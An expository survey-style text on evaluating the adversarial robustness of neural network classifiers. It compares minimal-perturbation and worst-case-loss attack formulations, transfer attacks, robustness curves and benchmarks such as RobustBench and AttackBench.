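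Researchers disagree about which form suits an attacker and which suits an assessor. Liang and colleagues associate the worst-case-loss form with an attacker, who wants an input that looks like the original but fools the network. They recommend the minimal-perturbation form for measurement because it gives a radius for every input. Biggio and Roli assign the worst-case-loss form to both attacker and assessor, and call it a misconception that adversarial examples should be minimally perturbed. In their view, an attacker will use the full range of feasible changes to make the classifier as confident as possible in the wrong answer, so an assessor should test against that attack. They reserve minimal perturbations for studying how sensitive a network is.

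### Where the disagreement comes from

Biggio and Roli trace the two forms to different starting points. Their own group was studying how to evade spam and malware detectors, where a real opponent gains from each success. Szegedy and colleagues wanted to interpret what image networks had learned. They looked for the smallest change that would alter a label, expecting it to affect the background or the shape of the object, and were surprised that it was almost invisible. Although their question needed no attacker, the survey *Security Matters* (2018) describes their formula as the earliest and most widely used way to define an attack. It adds that the smallest change may not be enough for some attackers, who instead want the greatest effect on the network's confidence within a fixed amount of distortion.

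Biggio and Roli also object that minimal perturbations can support guarantees only against an average level of perturbation. That is true if the tester reports only the average radius. If two inputs have radii of 0.1 and 0.5, the average is 0.3, but a perturbation limit of 0.2 allows an error on the first input. A tester can see this from the individual radii but not from their average.

Biggio and Roli's stronger evidence comes from testing a defence on a robot's vision system that recognised 28 kinds of object. The defended version rejected any image whose internal features were far from those of the training images. This helped only against small perturbations, because larger ones gave the image the same features as the wrong class, even though the picture still looked nothing like that object. A tester who built minimal perturbations against the undefended system and replayed them on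 the defended one could have badly overrated the defence. Biggio and Roli add that Carlini and Wagner used high-confidence attacks to break several defences proposed against minimal perturbations.

### What the searcher knows in advance

The choice of form depends less on who is searching than on which quantity they know beforehand. The same spammer can need either form.

| Known in advance | Example | Form that answers the question | What the other form adds |
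|---|---|---|---|
| A required effect | The filter must pass the email | Minimal-perturbation: the cheapest sufficient edit | How much more effect a larger edit would have |
| A budget | Changing more than ten words would spoil the message | Worst-case-loss: the strongest effect of ten changes | How many of the ten a bare success needs |
| A safety tolerance | A process can withstand an error of 4 °C | Minimal-perturbation: how accurate the sensors must be | The worst error with the sensors already installed |
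| An operating range | Grid loads stay between 60% and 100% of nominal | Worst-case-loss: the largest error in that range | How far loads must move from a normal pattern to cause a violation |
| None of these | A researcher wants to understand a new network | Either form, run at many settings | Little, if both searches are exact |

An attacker may need to change the label while keeping the perturbation within a size limit, but this can be impossible. Balda and colleagues prove that, for a linearised classifier, no perturbation meets both requirements if the limit is below the score gap divided by the dual norm of the gradient. They therefore enforce one requirement and get as close as possible to the other. Enforcing the limit may leave the label unchanged, and enforcing the label change may make the perturbation visible.

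For networks that output numbers, Balda and colleagues have the attacker maximise the output error, because there is no decision boundary to cross. However, the system that uses the output can create a boundary by reacting at a set threshold. In the EEG attack described earlier, an attacker might only need to raise the drowsiness estimate past that threshold.

A system may ignore answers that the network gives with low confidence. *New CleverHans Feature* (2018), which describes an addition to a software library of attacks, therefore distinguishes two attackers. An attacker who wants as many errors as possible should stop working on an input once the network gets it wrong and use the remaining computation on other inputs. If the attacker faces a confidence threshold, they should continue until the network's confidence in the wrong answer exceeds it.

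The second attacker can still use the minimal-perturbation form by raising the tolerance. Suppose the linear classifier with margin −1.5 + 3δ₁ + 4δ₂ has only two classes. At a tie, its confidence in each answer is 50%. For 90% confidence in the wrong answer, the margin must reach ln 9, or about 2.2, so the smallest sufficient ℓ2 perturbation grows from 0.3 to 0.74. Raising the tolerance also addresses the objection by Biggio and colleagues that a defender can defeat a barely successful attack by moving the threshold slightly. An attacker who knows how far the threshold might move can add that amount to the tolerance, while one who doesn't know has a good reason to use the whole budget.

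### Attacking a model without seeing it

The case for a larger change is strongest when the attacker has to build it on a surrogate, a substitute model that only resembles the target. Suppose the surrogate is the linear classifier above, but the target's margin is

−1.6 + 3.2δ₁ + 3.6δ₂.

The smallest perturbation that produces a tie on the surrogate is (0.18, 0.24), with length 0.3. It gives a margin of −0.16 on the target, which still classifies the input correctly. Extending the perturbation to length 0.4 gives (0.24, 0.32) and raises the target's margin to 0.32, which causes a misclassification.

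Here the two models' gradients point in nearly the same direction. In general, moving a distance t along the surrogate's gradient raises a linear target's margin by

t × (length of the target's gradient) × (cosine of the angle between the gradients).

If the target's margin starts at −1.5, its gradient has length 5, and the cosine is 0.25, the attacker needs a perturbation of length 1.2, four times the target's own radius of 0.3.

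Demontis, Melis and colleagues (2018), in *Why Do Adversarial Attacks Transfer?*, identify the same two influences, the size of the target's gradients and their alignment with the surrogate's, and add a third, how much the surrogate's loss varies with its training data. An irregular loss can lead the search to a local optimum that does not exist on the target, so simpler surrogates often work better. They use maximum-confidence attacks throughout because, they say, these are widely known to transfer better, though they acknowledge that such attacks need larger changes.

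Greater confidence on the surrogate does not always help the attacker. Biggio and colleagues warn that a search can end in a region with little training data, where the surrogate predicts the target's behaviour poorly. They therefore add a term to the attack that favours points resembling known legitimate examples. The attacker may then need more changes to reach the same score on the surrogate, but has a better chance of evading the target.

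Other experiments mostly support using larger changes. *Transfer Attacks Revisited* (2022) cites earlier findings that high-confidence examples transfer better and that relaxing the norm limit also helps. But minimal-perturbation attacks do not always transfer badly. In *Robustness Evaluation and Detection of Transferable Adversarial Attacks in ML-Based NIDS* (2026), a study of network intrusion detectors, DeepFool, which looks for a small perturbation, was among the three most transferable attacks, alongside PGD and FGSM. This may be because DeepFool often goes well past the smallest sufficient change, as it did in the earlier curved example. Carlini and Wagner's ℓ2 attack, which usually finds smaller perturbations, had an average success rate of 47%.

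An assessor should not take failed transfer as a sign of safety. In *What Makes Adversarial Examples Transfer Across Deepfake Detectors?* (2026), examples that one attack built on a single detector fooled another detector 7.21% of the time on average. The average rose to 91.90% when the test counted a success if an example from any available source detector worked, because examples from different sources worked on different images. The higher figure is an upper bound, since a real attacker would need feedback from the target to know which example to use.

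### What a larger change costs in visibility

Dai, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Pareto-Improving Adversarial Attacks with Primal-Dual Regularization*, measured this effect for attacks on image classifiers. They built perturbations for 1,000 images on one surrogate network and tested them on seven others. The table shows results at an ℓ∞ limit of 16/255. It includes LPIPS, the feature-based distance from the original image, and NIQE, which measures how unnatural the altered image looks on its own. Lower is better for both.

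| Attack | Success rate | LPIPS | NIQE |
|---|---|---|---|
| PGD | 32.0% | 0.155 | 8.29 |
| MI-FGSM | 42.9% | 0.289 | 13.08 |
| DIM | 57.1% | 0.296 | 10.34 |
| GRA | 74.7% | 0.262 | 7.88 |
| MDCSMEF | 81.2% | 0.214 | 7.08 |
| OPS | 96.1% | 0.293 | 6.75 |

PGD is the least visible attack by LPIPS, but it also fails most often. The stronger attacks use the same perturbation limit and find directions that work on more networks, for example by averaging gradients over several steps or over transformed copies of the image. The more successful of these are not always more visible, and OPS even has a better NIQE score than PGD.

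Dai and colleagues then varied the limit from 2/255 to 32/255 and compared attacks at equal success rates. The stronger attacks reached PGD's 32% success rate with much smaller limits, and at those limits they scored better than PGD on the image-quality measures. Comparing attacks at a fixed success rate amounts to a minimal-perturbation test on a whole set of images, because it finds the smallest limit that achieves that rate. An attacker who needs only a 32% success rate would therefore do better with a strong attack and a small limit, even though PGD's changes appear less visible when every attack has the same limit.

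Dai and colleagues also combined the worst-case-loss form with a penalty, keeping the hard limit but subtracting a multiple of the largest single pixel change from the loss. With OPS, this lowered LPIPS from 0.293 to 0.257 and reduced the success rate only from 96.1% to 95.7%. With MI-FGSM, LPIPS fell from 0.289 to 0.198 and the success rate rose slightly, to 44.2%. In most cases the largest pixel change still equalled the limit. They think the images improved because fewer pixels changed by the full amount, which an ℓ∞ size does not measure.

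The success rates are averages over all eight networks, including the surrogate, so they overstate transfer. If PGD fooled the surrogate on every image, its average on the other seven would be about 22%. This correction makes almost no difference for OPS. The study also measures image quality with formulas instead of asking human viewers, and it tests only digital images. A printed pattern that must work from several distances and angles may need a much larger change.

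### Two safety factors

An assessor often knows both the operating range and the tolerance. Suppose a process applies the linear network 3x₁ + 4x₂ to readings from two sensors, whose combined error has an ℓ2 norm of at most 1, and can withstand an output error of up to 10. Output error is measured against the output for error-free readings, because a sensor error does not change the physical state. For simplicity, suppose the network is exact on those readings.

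The worst error is 5 and the robustness radius is 2, so the assessor can calculate two safety factors:

- The output safety factor is the tolerance divided by the worst error, τ/L(ε) = 10/5 = 2.
- The input safety factor is the radius divided by the limit, R(τ)/ε = 2/1 = 2.

The factors agree for any linear network measured this way, because both equal τ/(gε), where g is the gain.

This agreement does not always hold for nonlinear networks. Let u = 3x₁ + 4x₂, and suppose both true readings are 0. The table compares the linear network with two nonlinear ones. The output of the first grows faster once u passes 5, and the output of the second stays between −9 and 9.

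| Network output | Worst error at limit 1 | Output safety factor | Radius for tolerance 10 | Input safety factor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| u | 5 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| u + 10 × max(u − 5, 0) | 5 | 2 | 1.09 | 1.09 |
| u, cut off at −9 and 9 | 5 | 2 | none | unlimited |

All three networks have the same output safety factor, but the second can tolerate almost no increase in sensor error. If the sensor error reaches 1.1, the second network's output error jumps to 10.5 and exceeds the tolerance, while the linear network's is only 5.5. The third network's output error can never exceed a tolerance of 10, however large the sensor error. But if the process turns out to withstand an error of only 8, the third network's input safety factor falls to 1.6.

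The assessor should choose the factor that covers the less certain quantity. The input factor is more useful if the sensors might be worse than their specification, and the output factor if the tolerance might be too loose. Both factors always give the same pass or fail result, because their inverse relation means that either both are above 1 or neither is.

An imperfect search makes both factors look too large, so an assessor who needs a guaranteed minimum for either one needs a certificate.

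### What the standards ask for

Official guidance leans towards fixing the perturbations and the pass mark before the test. Under a draft ISO/IEC standard on statistical testing (2025), developers must describe the perturbations a system should withstand and how strong they are, and must set and justify thresholds before the assessment. They must test each perturbation separately where possible, then in meaningful combinations.

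In one kind of test, the assessor applies a known perturbation to many inputs and passes the system if its failure rate is below a threshold. This resembles the worst-case-loss form because the permitted changes are set before the test. But one of the draft's examples swaps neighbouring characters at random to imitate typing errors. This only samples the permitted changes, so passing is weaker evidence than withstanding a search for the worst typo.

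The draft ISO/IEC standard gives more cautious guidance on the minimal-perturbation form. It describes a statistical method that estimates a lower bound on the smallest perturbation that changes a network's decision. It recommends using such methods to compare models, not in isolation as an absolute assessment of robustness. This caution makes sense for an estimate, because sampling can miss the place where the output changes fastest. That reason does not apply to a radius that a verifier has proved. ISO/IEC issued the draft for comment in December 2025, so the final standard may differ.

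Two earlier documents in the series cover proof as well as testing. ISO/IEC's *Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2021) is an overview and sets no requirements. Its goals for formal methods include a "maximum stable space for perturbation resistance", which is close to a robustness radius. It also suggests asking whether a system always stays within specified safety bounds, which is closer to the worst-case-loss form. ISO/IEC's (2023) standard on formal methods starts with the domain of inputs and then covers criteria for stability and sensitivity.

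## Testing at one limit or at every limit

A robustness radius or a worst-case loss describes one input, but developers usually compare networks over a whole test set. Their standard measure is robust accuracy, which they can compute directly from the radii.

If ties count as errors, a perturbation of size ε or less can fool the network exactly when the input's radius is at most ε. For N inputs,

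robust accuracy at ε = (number of inputs with a radius above ε) / N.

Suppose network A has radii of 0, 0.12, 0.25, 0.45 and 0.70 on five images. The first radius is 0 because the network gets that image wrong without any perturbation. Three of the five radii are above 0.2, so robust accuracy is 60% at a limit of 0.2. Only one is above 0.5, so robust accuracy is 20% at a limit of 0.5. Plotting robust accuracy against the limit ε gives the robustness curve, a staircase that starts at 80% and drops by 20 percentage points at each of the four positive radii.

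One minimal-perturbation run on each image therefore gives the whole curve. A worst-case-loss run with a limit of 0.2 gives only the 60% at that limit. If the search is exact, the curve is at least 60% at smaller limits and at most 60% at larger ones, but measuring each additional point takes another run. Real searches find perturbations at least as large as the true radius, so a measured curve lies on or above the true one at every limit.

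### Curves that cross

Suppose network B has radii of 0.16, 0.22, 0.27, 0.33 and 0.36 on the same five images.

| Limit | Network A | Network B |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 80% | 100% |
| 0.1 | 80% | 100% |
| 0.2 | 60% | 80% |
| 0.3 | 40% | 40% |
| 0.4 | 40% | 0% |
| 0.6 | 20% | 0% |

A test at 0.2 ranks B first, and a test at 0.4 ranks A first. Both results are correct, and neither predicts the other.

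In *How to compare adversarial robustness of classifiers from a global perspective*, Risse, Göpfert and Göpfert (2020) found such crossings in real networks when they compared five ways of training a small CIFAR-10 classifier. The table gives robust accuracy at three ℓ∞ limits, all within the range researchers commonly use.

| Training method | 1/255 | 4/255 | 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 40% | 1% | 0% |
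| Adversarial training | 62% | 32% | 8% |
| Training on a provable bound | 57% | 43% | 27% |
| Wide margins plus adversarial training | 58% | 37% | 16% |
| Wide margins for several norms | 46% | 26% | 9% |

Adversarial training comes first at 1/255 and last among the four robust methods at 8/255. It leads training on a provable bound by 5 points at 1/255 but trails it by 19 at 8/255. Risse and colleagues estimated these curves with PGD, which may miss more errors on some networks than on others. Such a difference could explain the one-point gap between 8% and 9%, but it is unlikely to explain a 24-point change.

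They also prove that two curves can cross any number of times. For any two finite sets of limits with no value in common, there is a data set and a pair of classifiers such that the first classifier is more robust at every limit in one set and the second is more robust at every limit in the other. They prove this by placing data points at chosen distances from each classifier's decision boundary, which works because a curve depends only on how many inputs have each radius.

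Most researchers nevertheless tested at one limit. Risse and colleagues looked at 22 robustness papers from three leading conferences in 2019 and 2020 and found that 12 used a single limit, five used a few and five covered an extensive range.

A curve can also show that training has fitted a network to one test. On pictures of handwritten digits and clothing, networks trained for an ℓ∞ limit of 0.1 had curves whose slope changed at about 0.1, which a test at 0.1 alone would not have shown. Risse and colleagues read this change as a possible sign that training had pushed the decision boundary only just past that distance.

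Changing the norm can make two classifiers' robust-accuracy curves cross or stop crossing. For a single linear classifier, a new norm only rescales the curve along the ε axis. With weights of (3, 4), the gain is 5 under ℓ2 and 7 under ℓ∞, so robust accuracy is the same at an ℓ∞ limit of 0.10 as at an ℓ2 limit of 0.14. The scaling factor can differ between classifiers, so their curves may cross under one norm but not the other.

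### The case for a fixed limit

The RobustBench leaderboard uses one limit for each norm and data set. In *RobustBench* (2020), Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues set it at 8/255 under ℓ∞ and 0.5 under ℓ2 for CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, and at 4/255 under ℓ∞ for ImageNet. They took these values from earlier work, reasoning that a perturbation within the limit should not change an image's true label. *Is RobustBench/AutoAttack a suitable Benchmark for Adversarial Robustness?* (2021) describes the 8/255 test on CIFAR-10 as the one researchers report most often. *VanillaBench* (2026) still calls RobustBench the most widely used standardised benchmark of its kind.

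Fixed limits make results comparable because every network on a leaderboard faces the same attacks at the same limit. The organisers run the test themselves instead of copying the developers' figures, several of which they found greatly overstated robust accuracy. They exclude networks that AutoAttack can't test reliably, such as those with random components or zero gradients. They also flag any result where Square Attack, which uses no gradients, lowers robust accuracy by more than 0.2 points after the gradient attacks have finished. They flagged the network by Xiao and colleagues for this reason, and restarting Square Attack 30 times then cut its robust accuracy from 18.5% to 7.4%.

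A fixed limit also saves computation. The tester can drop an image as soon as one attack finds an error, and AutoAttack runs each later attack only on the images where the earlier ones found none. Scionis and colleagues counted the forward and backward passes at the standard ℓ∞ limits. Across 13 networks, the average per image ranged from 192 for a network that failed on every image to 6,691 for one with a robust accuracy of 67.8%.

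Finally, the limit defines what a network is supposed to withstand. Croce and colleagues test networks against the threat that their developers trained them for. They cite criticism of an earlier benchmark, DEEPSEC, for using unfamiliar threats and excessively large perturbations. A developer who trains a network for 8/255 has not claimed that it withstands 32/255, so a low score at 32/255 is weak grounds for criticizing the network. Croce and colleagues do not treat a good score as proof of safety, because real threats may look nothing like a norm ball.

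RobustBench also lists accuracy on unaltered images, which is the curve's value at ε = 0, so readers get two points on each curve. Croce and colleagues found that every network with high robustness at 8/255 was noticeably less accurate on unaltered images than ordinary networks. Ordinary networks are far less accurate than these robust networks at 8/255, so the curves must cross somewhere between the two points. *VanillaBench* compares robust networks with ordinary ones and finds that the gap in accuracy has narrowed but is still substantial, especially on CIFAR-100.

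### Objections to the standard limit

Liang and colleagues prefer that testers report radii. They found no rigorous reason for the usual ℓ∞ limit of about 0.03, and they point out that requiring the label to stay unchanged would justify other values too.

Measurements by Risse and colleagues show that the right limit depends on the data. In their CIFAR-10 sample, the two closest images from different classes were 0.27 apart under ℓ∞. The image halfway between them is 0.135 from both and can receive only one label, so no classifier can be robust on both images at that limit. The highest sensible limit is therefore about 34/255, more than four times the standard 8/255, but this gives no reason to choose any particular lower limit. For German traffic signs, the closest pair was only 0.07 apart, so the highest sensible limit is 0.035, barely above 8/255.

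An arbitrary limit can still support a fair comparison if everyone uses it. Its arbitrariness is a stronger objection when someone takes the score as evidence that a network is safe in a particular use. The limit should then depend on how accurate the sensors are or what an attacker could do.

Liang and colleagues also argue that a lead at one limit may not hold at others, and the crossings above confirm this.

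Liang and colleagues also argue, less convincingly, that robust accuracy is unreliable because, when the limit is well above an image's radius, infinitely many perturbations may be equally good solutions and different solvers return different ones. They contrast this with the radius, which is one number whichever perturbation attains it. But the largest margin within a limit is also one number, and robust accuracy depends only on its sign. The main risk is that a search misses every damaging perturbation, which affects radii too, as their own cross-check under ℓ8 showed.

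Their strongest point is that radii show which inputs are weak. The usual ℓ1 limit for CIFAR-10 is 12, and a test at that limit counts an image with a radius of 1 and an image with a radius of 11 as the same kind of failure. The median radius in their sample was 7.29, so at least half of the images would count as failures. A minimal-perturbation run distinguishes between them without extra computation.

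### Scoring an attack against a pool

A measured curve depends on both the network and the attack. Cinà and colleagues built AttackBench to measure how much damage each attack misses. They tested 102 implementations of 20 attacks on nine networks, allowing each attack 2,000 forward and backward passes per image. To include fixed-limit attacks, they searched for the smallest limit at which each one succeeded.

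For every image, they then kept the smallest perturbation that any attack in the pool had found. These distances give the lowest curve that the pool can produce. The score compares areas under the curves, from zero up to ε₀, the limit at which the lowest curve reaches zero:

score = (accuracy without attack × ε₀ − attack's area) / (accuracy without attack × ε₀ − lowest area).

The product is the area that would remain if an attack found no errors within ε₀. Such an attack scores 0, and one that matches the pool's best result on every image scores 1. Including the product adjusts the score for differences between networks. Cinà and colleagues explain in *Evaluating the Evaluators* (2025) that the raw area depends on a network's accuracy before the attack, so testers can't compare it fairly across networks.

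The area under a robustness curve is the average radius of the inputs, because each of the N inputs adds 1/N to the curve's height until ε reaches that input's radius. If the area is measured only up to ε₀, any larger radius counts as ε₀ in the average.

Suppose the pool's best distances for network A equal the network's five radii. The lowest area is then 0.304, ε₀ is 0.70 and the product is 0.8 × 0.70 = 0.56. Another attack finds distances of 0, 0.15, 0.25, 0.60 and 0.90. The last distance counts as 0.70, so the overshoot on that image does not lower the attack's score. Its area is 0.34, and its score is (0.56 − 0.34)/(0.56 − 0.304) = 0.22/0.256, or 86%.

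Cinà and colleagues averaged each attack's scores over the networks for each data set. The table shows the leaders on CIFAR-10.

| Norm | Best attack | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| ℓ0 | σ-zero | 98.4% |
| ℓ1 | PDPGD | 93.2% |
| ℓ2 | DDN and APGD | 92.9% |
| ℓ∞ | APGD aimed at several classes | 97.6% |

APGD does well here, although it was designed for a fixed limit. No attack scored 100%, so even the best one missed some smaller perturbations that others found.

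The same attack can also score very differently in different software. Under ℓ1, Cinà and colleagues report 90.9% for APGD in its original code and 26% in ART, a popular library. They attribute the drop to ART's default of five random starts instead of one, which uses up the passes before the search can try smaller limits. The two scores may not be fully comparable, because their table lists the higher one under a version of APGD adapted to ℓ1. On ImageNet under ℓ∞, one library's APGD scored 97% when maximising DLR, while the original code scored 39.1% when maximising cross-entropy.

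The European AI Act sets robustness requirements for high-risk systems. *Evaluating the Evaluators* warns that an assessor who uses a faulty attack program could approve a network that a better program would easily fool. Cinà and colleagues therefore advise testers to check the program before they trust its result.

### Thirty networks, four norms

Since no single attack matched the pool, Scionis and colleagues looked for combinations that come close to it at a cost the tester can choose. They started from the seven minimal-perturbation solvers described earlier, and added runs aimed at each of nine wrong classes and, for the solvers that support them, runs from five random starting points. A greedy procedure then decided how to spend a total allowance of passes per image:

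1. Begin with no attacks.
2. For each attack, consider raising its allowance to any multiple of 100 passes, up to 1,000.
3. Work out how much each change would raise the average AttackBench score per extra pass.
4. Make the change with the largest gain, and repeat until the allowance runs out or nothing helps.

The procedure can miss the best combination, for example if two attacks are useful only together. Under ℓ∞, it allocated the first 4,000 passes to APGDmin with the DLR loss (2,400), APGDmin with cross-entropy (800) and FMN (800). The ensembles with 8,000 and 12,000 passes extend the smaller ones, so a tester can start with the smallest and continue later.

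Scionis and colleagues chose the attacks using 17 networks and tested them on 13 others, with 1,000 images per network. Of the 30 networks, 20 were CIFAR-10 networks and ten were ImageNet networks. Average scores on the 17 networks used for selection and the 13 used for testing differed by less than 0.4 points, so the choice of attacks carried over to new networks.

They compared the ensembles with AutoAttack on robust accuracy at the usual limits and on the score over the whole curve. To get AutoAttack's curve, they ran it at ten limits per network and joined the results with straight lines. The table shows the 12,000-pass ensembles on the 13 held-out networks. In the last row, a negative number means that the ensemble found more errors.

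| | ℓ1 | ℓ2 | ℓ∞ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average score over the curve, AutoAttack | 97.8% | 97.1% | 99.2% |
| Average score over the curve, ensemble | 98.9% | 99.6% | 99.6% |
| Networks where the ensemble matches or beats AutoAttack over the curve | 13 | 12 | 10 |
| Networks where it does so at the standard limit | 10 | 13 | 5 |
| Average difference in robust accuracy at the standard limit, in points | −0.6 | −1.5 | +0.2 |

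The ensembles' clearest advantage is under ℓ2. On an ImageNet network by Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues, robust accuracy at the standard limit was 20.3% under AutoAttack and 15.5% under the ensemble, so AutoAttack missed errors on about one image in 20. Under ℓ1, the ensemble needs its full allowance of passes, because with 4,000 it matched or beat AutoAttack's curve on only eight of the 13 networks.

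Under ℓ∞, the norm that researchers test most, AutoAttack stays slightly ahead at the standard limit. The average difference is 0.2 percentage points, and the largest on any held-out network is 0.9. Scionis and colleagues note that this comparison favours AutoAttack, because they chose their attacks for the whole curve. But AutoAttack also needed less computation, with no more than 6,691 passes per image on average, so a tester who wants only the leaderboard figure has no reason to switch.

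The comparison over the whole curve may favour the ensembles. Joining AutoAttack's measured points with straight lines makes it look weaker than it is wherever its true curve falls below those lines. The pool of attacks that defines a perfect score also contains the ensembles' own attacks but not AutoAttack. These effects could account for much of the 0.4-point gap under ℓ∞. They are less likely to explain the gap under ℓ2, where the ensemble was also at least as strong as AutoAttack on every network at the standard limit.

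AutoAttack has no ℓ0 version to compare with. The ensemble scored between 98.1% and 99.8% under that norm on the held-out networks, so it nearly matched the full pool. The pool's own estimates may still be some way from the true radii.

A tester who has the resources can use both methods. Each gives an upper bound on robust accuracy, so the lower of the two values at any limit is the better estimate.

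### How much the ranking moves

Scionis and colleagues also ranked the networks by their AutoAttack results at ten limits. In these rankings, 17 of the 20 CIFAR-10 networks moved by at least five places under ℓ2, and all ten ImageNet networks moved by at least two under ℓ∞. Ranks can exaggerate small differences, though. The three most robust CIFAR-10 networks were only 1.2 points apart at 8/255.

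Far fewer pairs of networks changed order only above the standard limit. Scionis and colleagues found one such pair under ℓ∞, both trained on ImageNet. At 4/255, the network by Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues had a robust accuracy of 54.1% and one by Chen and Lee had 45.3%, but the order reversed at larger limits. This suggests that most reordering under ℓ∞ happens at smaller limits, where accuracy on unaltered images matters more. The leaderboard's order may therefore be more reliable for larger perturbations than for smaller ones.

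### What an area score hides

To rank networks without choosing a limit, Scionis and colleagues propose a Defense Optimality Index. For each image, they take the largest radius that any network in the comparison achieves. A network's score is the area under its own curve divided by the area under the curve for these best radii. Since each area is an average radius, this is

score = (network's average radius) / (average of the largest radius for each image).

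For networks A and B, the largest radii are 0.16, 0.22, 0.27, 0.45 and 0.70, with an average of 0.36. A scores 0.304/0.36, or 84%, and B scores 0.268/0.36, or 74%. But B is more robust at every limit below 0.22, and A overtakes it only when the limit reaches 0.33. An engineer whose sensors are never off by more than 0.15 should choose B, which makes no errors in that range. A has the larger area because of two images with large radii, so Biggio and Roli's objection to average radii applies fully here.

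The same thing happens with real networks. Under ℓ2 on CIFAR-10, a network by Wang and colleagues has a robust accuracy of 70.3% at the standard limit of 0.5, compared with 58.9% for one by Maini and colleagues. But the network by Maini and colleagues has the higher area score, 60.4% compared with 59.5%. Someone who expected perturbations of size 0.5 and chose by area score would therefore lose about 11 points of robust accuracy. Scionis and colleagues acknowledge that an area score doesn't show at which perturbation sizes a network is strong, and they advise practitioners to consider which sizes matter for their use.

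The score gives equal weight to every limit up to the largest of the best radii, and its definition does not guarantee that perturbations that large leave the true label unchanged. Stopping at a smaller limit would avoid this, but the tester would again have to pick a limit.

The percentages depend on which networks are in the comparison, but the order does not. Suppose we add a third network to A and B, with a radius of 0.5 on every image. The average of the largest radii rises to 0.54, and the scores fall to 56% for A and 50% for B. Both fall in the same proportion, so A stays ahead. A score of 80% under one norm and 70% under another is therefore weak evidence about which threat a network handles better. Scionis and colleagues fix and publish their set of networks so that later scores will use the same reference.

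The order of the networks depends on the attacks, because an attack that misses errors on one network inflates that network's area. The order was the same with 4,000, 8,000 and 12,000 passes in six of the eight combinations of norm and data set. This shows that it is stable when the same attacks run for longer, though a new kind of attack could still change it.

The choice of norm matters even more. A CIFAR-10 network that Gowal and colleagues trained for ℓ∞ ranks first of 20 under that norm, but 13th under ℓ0, 14th under ℓ1 and 16th under ℓ2. Another, which Jiang and colleagues trained for ℓ1, ranks in the top three under ℓ0, ℓ1 and ℓ2, but 16th under ℓ∞. Reporting results at every limit under only one norm would not show either change in rank.

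A tester can also use whole curves to reject a weak network early. Scionis and colleagues compared an established network, attacked with 12,000 passes, with a new candidate attacked with 4,000. More passes can only lower the candidate's curve, so if it already lies below the established network's curve everywhere, they reject the candidate and skip the remaining 8,000 passes. The rule correctly predicts the result of the full test, but it doesn't prove that the candidate is less robust, because a better attack might lower the established network's curve as well. To rule that out, the tester would need a certificate for the established network that lies above the candidate's measured curve.
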